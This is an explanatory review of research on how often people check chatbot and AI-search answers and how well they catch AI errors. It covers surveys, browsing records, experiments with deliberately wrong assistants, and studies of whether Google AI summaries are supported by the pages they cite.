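In Pyae's survey of frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and 11% disagreed. When he asked what kinds of output they always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 48% work-related material, while 9% said they rarely verify anything. Many respondents were in computing or engineering and may know more about chatbots' mistakes than other users do.

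Polls that companies publish to attract attention are weaker evidence. National Law Review's press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports that 17% of respondents consistently check AI answers, and that about 9% had made decisions based on AI while rarely or never verifying what it told them. A writer could cite this poll to argue either that few people check or that few people are reckless.

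The poll also found that 72% of AI users turn to Google when they want to check an AI answer. Google was a more independent check before it began answering questions with AI. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against the summary at the top of a Google search is comparing two AI answers, which may share a mistake if they draw on the same websites.

Ryser and colleagues cite two more polls from 2025. In an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees used AI output without verifying it. The consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly check. These numbers could be consistent with Pyae's despite the apparent conflict, because an employee who usually checks but sometimes doesn't could truthfully report checking in one survey and not checking in another.

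### How far the two kinds of evidence disagree

The table puts the browsing and conversation records first and the surveys after them, ending with the one by Warren and colleagues.

| Source | Sample and date | What researchers recorded or asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults, March 2025 | Next click after a Google search with an AI summary | Source in summary: 1% of visits; ordinary result: 8% (15% without a summary) |
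| Agarwal and Sen | 770 US Chrome users, January–February 2026 | Any click to an outside site, in searches for which Google had a summary | 28% of searches with summary shown; 46% with it hidden |
| Anthropic | 9,830 Claude conversations, January 2026 | Fact-checking visible in the conversation | 3.7 points lower when Claude made documents, code or similar |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot news users in 27 markets, 2026 report | How often they click through to original news sources | 42% always or often |
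| Yun and Bickmore | 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, published 2025 | Whether they cross-checked the information | 19% |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 chatbot users, mostly German and Swiss, December 2024–January 2025 | Whether they verify the information they receive | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% never |
| Pyae | 153 frequent users, mostly students, published 2026 | "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it" | 67% agree |
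| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, published 2026 | Whether they check AI answers | 94.7% at least some of the time |

Most people say in surveys that they check, while browsing records show very little checking, because the surveys count people and the records count searches. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say that she checks some of the time, as nearly all of Warren's respondents did, but a record of her behaviour would show a rate of 2%.

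Surveys that ask whether people check "always" or "often" are harder to explain this way. If the 42% in the Reuters survey click through from at least half of their answers, everyone else never does, and both groups ask the same number of questions per person, then people click through from at least 21% of answers. That is about twenty times the rate at which Pew's panel opened the sources in summaries, and more than twice the rate at which they opened any page that Google listed. It is lower than the 28% of searches in which Agarwal and Sen's control group visited an outside site, but many of those visits had nothing to do with checking.

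Even this comparison mixes different products. The Reuters respondents had chosen to ask a chatbot about the news, while Pew's panel had searched Google and got a summary whether they wanted one or not. People may care more about an answer they asked for. None of these studies measured how often people who use chatbots for news click on the sources, so they can't show whether the 42% is too high, or by how much.

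Survey respondents can also count checks that leave no trace in a browser, such as asking a doctor. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, consulting a health professional was the most common way of confirming information from the internet, though only 30% of those who answered chose it. Such checks could explain why people who rarely click on links say they often check. They are a weaker explanation for people who say they check every answer, since few people call a doctor about everything they look up.

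When people are asked about their habits in general, they probably think of occasions that mattered, such as a medical question or a university essay. They may forget the dozens of times they asked for a synonym or the name of an actor. A quarter of Ryser's respondents said they decide whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake. If most of their questions are trivial, these people could check nearly every important answer and still check few answers overall. Browsing records would miss this pattern unless researchers sorted the searches by how much was at stake, which neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen did.

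Some respondents surely exaggerate as well, because most people think they ought to check. NewsBusters' *Fact-Check the News You’re Getting, Question Major Media Reports, Americans Agree* (2026), an article on a conservative media-criticism site, describes a Pew survey in which 94% of both Democrats and Republicans called it important to do their own research into the accuracy of news. Fewer, 82%, said they do this at least sometimes. The survey asked about news, not AI, but when nearly everyone agrees on the right thing to do, some people will claim to do it when they don't. Ryser's respondents who said they always verify, but who also accept some summaries without checking them against the source, are a direct example.

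The wording of the question also matters. Yun and Bickmore asked about information that people had already obtained from a particular kind of source, and got the lowest rate of the surveys in the table. Pyae asked whether people agreed with a description of a careful user, and got a much higher rate. The samples differ in other ways, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but people asked about a particular occasion have less room to describe how they would like to behave.

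Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recording what people do and then asking the same people how often they check. Ryser and colleagues propose comparing survey responses with chat logs. A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's would also record visits to other websites. Researchers could ask a short question after a random sample of AI answers to learn about checks the software misses, such as phone calls or comparisons with facts people remember.

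## What do people do when the chatbot is wrong?

Browsing records show that people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer, but not whether the answer was wrong or whether anyone noticed. Several research groups have studied this with experiments in which they knew when the AI would be wrong. In most of these experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers.

### Choosing a car with AI or a search engine

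The experiment closest to everyday life, reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), is about shopping. In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 American online workers to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some participants had an ordinary search engine, while others had a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which answered questions in plain text without links.

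The tool was mostly reliable for the first four choices. In the fifth, it tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the instructions specified seats folded down. This made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

On the first four choices, people with the AI tool were right 95% of the time and people with the search engine were right 92% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group took about half as long. On the fifth choice, 47% of the AI group were right, compared with 93% of the search group.

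Even the 47% overstates how well the AI group caught errors. Of the 51 people in that group, 27 got a wrong answer from the tool, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 had asked in a way that produced the right figures. So nobody caught the error, although with only 27 people the true detection rate among similar workers could be as high as 13%. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), adds that the wrong figure was abnormally small, yet nobody asked again. Afterwards, the AI group and the search group rated their tools equally reliable.

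A second experiment with 120 workers tested whether a warning would help. On the task where the tool was likely to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without a warning. With a warning that highlighted in red the numbers the model had generated with low probability, 53% chose correctly, and 58% did when the tool also marked high-probability numbers in green. People who saw the highlighting asked more follow-up questions. Asking again was a good way to check in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question on that task except the first. With an ordinary chatbot, asking again may produce the same mistake.

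### Puzzles with an assistant that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, and published their plans before collecting the data. Each person worked on seven puzzles. Most had ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

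In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. The others consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments. It includes puzzles for which they had the assistant but did not consult it.

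| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, an assistant that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People opened it on 53% of puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it. People followed about 80% of the wrong answers they got, so in roughly a third of the cases where they followed one, they would have solved the puzzle without the assistant. In the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer.

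People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since they solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it, because the assistant's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

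The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as participants with unlimited time (72% versus 75%). But when they rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one.

The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

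Wrong answers still hurt people who received payment and feedback. They solved 64% of puzzles without an assistant and 46% with one that was wrong, a loss of 19 points. In the other group the loss was 12 points. The difference between these losses is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong assistant. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but because people received both together, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

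### Why reports give both 80% and 73%

Both figures measure how often people followed the assistant when they consulted it and it was wrong. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone. The 73.2% combines all the experiments, including people under time pressure and people who received payment and feedback. This last group followed only 58% of wrong answers. In the rest of the combined cases, people rejected the assistant's answer and either found the right one (19.7%) or got the puzzle wrong in some other way (7.1%).

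In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw rounded up, saying that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time". Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reported the 73.2% figure as a result across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, which a reader could easily take to mean that people accepted bad reasoning in nearly three-quarters of all trials. By a rough calculation from the published counts, only about 2,000 of the trials involved someone consulting an assistant that was wrong.

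Neither number includes people who didn't consult the assistant. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles it would have answered wrongly, and followed 80% of the wrong answers they received. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it would have answered wrongly.

### Film questions the AI could not answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Participants could leave any question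 unanswered.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the groups with no money at stake. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average among people with no money at stake rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

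The last three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. In the final experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically beside each question, as a search summary does.

| | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
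| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Experiment with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment with payment reminders | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment with automatic AI answers | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Experiment with confidence ratings | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment with payment reminders | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment with automatic AI answers | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

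Paying people made them less inclined to rely on the AI. When they had to ask for its answer, they asked less often, and they were right more often in all three experiments. But they were still much less accurate than people without AI, and they still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment with confidence ratings, someone with average results would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it.

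The accuracy figures count "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so they understate the harm. In the experiment with payment reminders, people who had neither AI nor payment answered about two-thirds of the questions, and about 41% of the answers they gave were right. With AI, they answered nearly every question, and 11% of their answers were right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people who followed it were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But nobody had told the participants that the model was bad at these questions, and someone who had found chatbots right about films before could reasonably expect them to be right again. The experiments do show that people either couldn't tell that these answers were wrong or didn't try to.

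The baseline also varied between experiments. Without AI or payment, people declined to answer 44% of questions in one experiment but only 17% in the one that asked for confidence ratings. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged people to guess. AI reduced "I don't know" answers in every experiment, but the size of the drop depends on how researchers ask the questions.

### Do people learn that a chatbot is unreliable?

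Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might learn when to doubt it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested whether participants still believed it.

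A chatbot that had been wrong in four conversations was less persuasive than one that had been right, but only when participants found out after each conversation whether their answer was right. With this feedback, the chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equivalent.

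The chatbot was generally about as persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer as for a right one. It was more persuasive for right answers only among people who had been very confident in their own answer.

These results help explain why confidence stayed high in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which gave no feedback. They also suggest that the results of the third experiment were partly due to feedback. People get less feedback in daily life, and it often comes late.

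### Is "cognitive surrender" different from overreliance?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a specific job, such as arithmetic on a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a person who surrenders adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they see as particular errors rather than a general habit of dependence.

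By these definitions, overreliance depends on whether the accepted answer is wrong, while surrender depends on how the person came to accept it. Someone who copies a right answer without thinking has surrendered but not overrelied. A person can also overrely without surrendering, for example by looking up a chatbot's wrong answer, finding a website with the same mistake and accepting it.

The experiments did not measure this difference. Shaw and Nave counted surrender as any case in which someone consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer, which is the usual definition of overreliance. A participant who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. They also counted people who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one as offloading, although those people had not let the assistant solve the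 problem.

Some of the results suggest that people did look at the answers. In the first experiment, they rejected 20% of wrong answers but only 7% of right ones, which would not have happened if they had all stopped thinking. But payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, so many could evidently have caught more errors than they did. This fits the idea that they had not been trying, though the feedback may also have taught them that this particular assistant was often wrong.

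Other researchers use the term "surrender" in different ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats surrender as an especially serious form of reliance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about students doing maths problems, argues that surrender is different in kind. It says that calculators and search engines made students faster without the loss of knowledge it reports for generative AI. If so, generative AI affects learning differently from older tools, but that doesn't show how closely students examine any one answer.

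*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) provides more direct evidence from software engineering students, who described how they stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. One student used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project, and it changed so many things at once that "it was difficult to know" whether it was on the right track. This student seems to have lost the ability to judge the work, rather than not bothering to.

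"Cognitive surrender" is therefore one possible explanation for overreliance. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much people scrutinize the AI's answer separately from what they finally answer, for example by asking them to explain an answer they had just accepted. They would also need to do this when the AI was right, since people can surrender then too. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person at the task.

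### How far the results apply to daily life

The assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was wrong almost every time. Current chatbots do much better on most everyday questions. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models got most of them right, but all three missed the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

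An 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers covers only the cases where the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and its user accepts 80% of those five, she accepts four wrong answers and is misled 4% of the time.

It is harder to say whether the 80% itself would hold for a more reliable chatbot. Research on older automation suggests that people check reliable systems less, in which case they would catch a smaller share of the errors. Frequent errors could have made participants more careful than they are at home, but only if they noticed them, and without feedback they mostly seem not to have. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would disappear as much with AI that is usually right. The shopping experiment came closest to a realistic error rate, with one hard question after four easy ones, and it had the lowest detection rate.

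The type of mistake probably matters more than how often it occurs. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the wrong answer that people were already inclined to believe, so intuition didn't help them notice the error. The film questions were about details that hardly anyone remembers. People would catch a chatbot much more easily if it put their own street in the wrong city. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason the effect should be limited to films, because any fluent answer should make people readier to respond. That may be true of questions people can't judge for themselves, but their study didn't test questions on subjects people knew well.

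Most participants were online workers or students, and they had little at stake. The use of online workers seems to be less of a concern than the low stakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the online group without payment or feedback followed 80% of wrong answers, the same share as laboratory participants in the first. But even 20 cents a puzzle, combined with feedback, made a clear difference. Still, many everyday questions to chatbots have stakes about as low as those in these experiments.

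Spatharioti and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, $4 in the first experiment and $5 in the second, with no bonus for being right. They acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. They argue that random assignment should have spread these participants evenly between the groups, so the difference between AI and search should still hold. This only partly solves the problem, because a search engine returns links rather than a verdict, and the same misunderstanding would therefore lead to wrong choices mainly in the AI group.

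The most important limit of these experiments as evidence about checking is that participants could seldom look anything up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, as did Jones and colleagues. Spatharioti and colleagues expected people to use only the tool provided, and avoided bonuses, partly because these might tempt people to look elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source. These experiments measure how often people spot an error by thinking about it or by asking the same system again. People at home can also open a website or ask a friend, although the browsing records suggest that they often don't. Of the chatbot experiments described so far, only the one by Yazan and colleagues both let people go anywhere online and recorded where they went.

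## Who checks, and does checking make them more accurate?

Yazan and colleagues let the 199 people in their experiment check the chatbot's answers anywhere online, but this freedom did not make up for the chatbot's errors. By a rough calculation from their statistical model, a participant had about a 70% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty when the chatbot was right, and about a 23% chance when it was wrong. Guessing among the four options would have given a 25% chance.

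The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have answered incorrectly without one. The questions were hard. One asked for the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot gave the wrong answer, 2000, which is when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. Yazan and colleagues count 2009 as the correct answer, because France recognised it as a basic right that year.

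### People who always check and people who never do

On each question, a little over 60% of participants opened at least one other page. That is far more checking than browsing records show, and the experiment probably encouraged it, since participants were given a search button and knew the researchers were recording their browsing. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they would have to install the tracking extension, so those who stayed may also have been unusual.

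Leaving aside chatbots and AI summaries, most people opened web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Only 54 opened them for some questions but not others.

When Yazan and colleagues asked people afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, most often when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people opened web pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of those 115 must have opened them either every time or never. Some may have had a rule that happened to apply to all six questions, which were all obscure. Others may have thought they were more selective than they were.

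There was no detectable difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. So either people did not decide what to check based on whether an answer sounded wrong, or the wrong answers sounded as good as the right ones.

People hardly ever checked by following the chatbot's own links, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

### Trust helps only when the chatbot is right

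The table shows which measures were associated with accuracy in the experiment. Each number is the odds of a right answer for people one standard deviation higher on a measure, relative to people one standard deviation lower, after allowing for the other measures. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high, and 0.5 means they were half as high. "Unclear" marks results that could easily be due to chance.

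| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| More familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Knows more AI terms | 0.9 (unclear) | 1.5 |
| Thought the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Opened more AI sources | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) |
| Opened more ordinary web pages | 0.9 (unclear) | 1.1 (unclear) |

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they accepted more of its answers. They were also much less likely to open ordinary web pages. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. People who looked up the answers and kept finding mistakes would probably have reported less trust, so some of the link may be due to checking changing people's trust.

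Familiarity with the topic followed the same pattern and didn't help people spot mistakes. On average, people rated their familiarity at about 2 out of 7, so even the more familiar ones may not have known much. A little knowledge can also make a wrong answer look right. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered that it was a mosquito. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. Someone who had heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal might have accepted the chatbot's answer without noticing the words "single" and "man-eating".

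People who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "large language model", were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but they did not check noticeably more often. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people were better at judging what they found. This is plausible, but the analysis did not control for education, so knowing the terms may partly reflect a better education.

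People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected many of its right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. They gave this rating after answering, so some may have called a question too hard because they had already found sources that disagreed with the chatbot. Still, if suspicion didn't improve accuracy with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, it would probably help even less with a better one.

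The researchers also randomly assigned participants to a friendly chatbot, whose answers used emojis and began "Amazing question!", or a neutral one that gave the same facts. The friendly version about doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, so friendliness may make people agree more in general. The friendly version did not measurably reduce participants' accuracy.

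### What prompts people to check?

In Pyae's survey, trust had no detectable link with how strongly people agreed that they double-check. This result and Yazan and colleagues' finding that people who trust chatbots open fewer web pages could both be true, because Pyae did not ask how people double-check. In the experiment, people with more trust were also more likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. If Pyae's respondents counted this as double-checking, their extra follow-up questions and fewer page visits could have cancelled out.

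Checking can also be a habit. One of Pyae's respondents usually trusted the chatbot but wrote, "i always check the response". Others had become wary after mistakes, most often errors in mathematics and invented references.

People who know that chatbots make mistakes don't always check their answers. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who use AI to find news, and all of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes one of the researchers, Nick Hagar, as saying that these users "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find the convenience worth it for most purposes. They still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. Twenty interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that some people who skip checking know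 the risk and choose to accept it.

Many of the people Hagar's group interviewed looked for a familiar name, such as CNN, among the citations, often without clicking on it. Some reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. This reasoning holds only if the answer matches what CNN reported.

People may also ask a different question when they check a chatbot than when they search. For *When the source is a bot* (2026), Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 adults research everyday scientific questions with both Google and Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources. In one task, the participants had to advise a friend who was thinking of buying an expensive juice detox kit.

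On Google, everyone consulted at least three sources, and 23 people opened an official or academic one even when it was not among the first results. With Bing Chat, half of the participants clicked on the sources it listed, but only to check whether it had summarised them correctly, not whether the sources themselves were any good. In effect, this check had replaced comparing reliable sources to see whether they agreed.

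The interviewers watched participants over video, which Dabran-Zivan and colleagues acknowledge may have made people more diligent. The sessions took place in summer 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Even so, the participants' way of checking is natural with any chatbot that lists its sources, and how useful it is depends on what those sources can confirm.

### What a citation can confirm

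When Pyae asked people what would make them confident enough not to double-check, the most common request was for sources. AI summaries on Google usually provide them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 of these summaries in March and April 2026 by running searches trending in the United States. They used a language model to split the summaries into about 98,000 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

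The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by at least one cited page, and the cited pages conflicted on the remaining 1.4%.

The remaining 11% is the share of claims that the cited pages did not support, which is different from the share that were false. A claim that no cited page mentions may still be true, and even a claim that matches its source is false if the source is wrong. The share of unsupported claims may also be smaller than 11%, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts and videos. If those had supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would have fallen to about 5.3%. Some weather summaries also looked wrong only because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

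About 58% of the summaries contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. A typical summary made 12 claims and cited eight pages, so a reader who opened one page could easily miss the problem. Xu and colleagues write that a reader who sees only the summary can't detect when a source contradicts it. This applies to the 2.7% of cases where a source did so, though a reader could find the contradiction by opening the right page.

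The results were much worse for long medical questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used a classifier to compare the statements in the AI summaries with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages said to do.

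Xu and colleagues had found the opposite, with health among the best-supported topics at 95%. But that figure comes from only 74 summaries, and their searches were mostly short, while Agnoli's questions had a median length of 31 words and often asked about complicated cases. Xu and colleagues also used a more generous test, counting a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it up. The two groups used different software to judge support, so neither figure can be generalized to all AI summaries.

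Agnoli and colleagues then compared the summaries' citations with the quality of their medical advice. A language model graded each summary against criteria that doctors had written for that question. Summaries whose statements matched their sources scored no higher than those whose statements did not (correlation .01). Summaries with no citations scored about the same as the rest.

This casts doubt on the way people checked Bing Chat. Someone who opens a source and finds that the chatbot summarised it correctly may learn little about whether the advice as a whole is good. This is partly because summaries lost most of their marks for leaving out things that doctors thought important, and looking up the statements in a summary won't reveal those omissions. But Agnoli and colleagues compared scores for whole summaries and did not test whether supported statements were more often true than unsupported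 ones. For the parent in the example, opening the sources would still have been worthwhile.

### When searching makes people more wrong

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, opening more web pages had no detectable link with people's accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong, even though a search engine lets people look beyond the sources a chatbot chose. Similarly, in the German study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, using a checking tactic was almost uncorrelated with ending up with the right answer.

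Yazan and colleagues made searching less useful than usual by choosing questions that search engines also tend to get wrong. The chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, which was also the answer in a Wikipedia article. A person who doubted the chatbot and checked that article would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

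In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), people answered medical questions with an AI system and could consult other sources. Those who said they had searched the web were less likely to agree with the AI blindly and gave more accurate answers. However, people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. The experiment relied on people's own reports of whether they had searched.

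The strongest evidence that searching online can make people less accurate comes from research on news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with American adults. The researchers took popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked professional fact-checkers to rate them. Participants then judged whether each article was true, with or without encouragement to search online first. In three of the experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

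The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the chance that someone would call an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (unclear) |
| Same people before and after, articles 3–6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (unclear) |
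| Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people believe false articles more in every experiment. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true switched to false.

Searching generally raised belief in true articles too, so it seems to have made people more willing to believe what they read without making them much better at telling true from false. Most of the news people see is true, so a habit of searching could still leave them with more correct beliefs overall, but it would be a poor way to catch errors.

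To find out why, Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results people saw in the fifth experiment. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than those who had not searched.

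The researchers explain this with the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Unreliable sites copy each other's stories and use the same distinctive phrases, while reliable outlets may never mention the story. A search for one of those phrases therefore returns several pages that appear to confirm the story. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", and 63% of searches that included this phrase returned at least one unreliable site. No search that used "famine" without "engineered" returned any.

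About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. Aslett and colleagues did not randomly assign the results people saw, so those who saw unreliable sites may have differed in other ways. But the explanation fits the evidence well.

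Searching can also make people more sceptical. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos before searching, so they may have looked for reasons to reject them.

How much of this applies to chatbots depends on the error. A saver who looks up the ISA allowance should find the government's website at or near the top of the results, because reliable information on the allowance is plentiful. Someone checking a rumour that a chatbot has repeated may be in the same position as Aslett's participants. In either case, pasting the chatbot's sentence into a search box is riskier than asking a neutral question, because searching for a false claim tends to bring up pages by people who made the same mistake.

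### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers search differently, using a method called lateral reading. As Dabran-Zivan and colleagues describe it, a reader leaves an unfamiliar page early and opens new tabs to find out who is behind the page and what other sources say about the subject. A lateral reader who came across the famine article would look up the website that published it before trying to confirm the story. Because that search is about the publisher and does not repeat the article's phrases, it is less likely to lead into a data void.

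Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite research by Pimentel in which students got better at judging scientific websites when they combined lateral reading with other techniques, such as looking over the search results before clicking. Few people do this unprompted. In the Technion sessions, only one of the 30 participants looked up an author while using Google, and none asked Bing Chat about the expertise of its sources.

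The method needs some changes for chatbots. Looking up who is behind an answer leads to OpenAI or Google, which is little help in judging whether the answer is right. A reader can investigate the sources the chatbot cites, but the chatbot chose them, and Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries cited only 44% of the top five ordinary search results for the same question. Checking other reliable sources works as well for a chatbot's answer as for a website, provided the reader picks the sources herself.

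### Asking another AI

People can also check an AI answer with a second AI, which takes less effort than reading several websites. This helps less if the two systems make the same mistakes.

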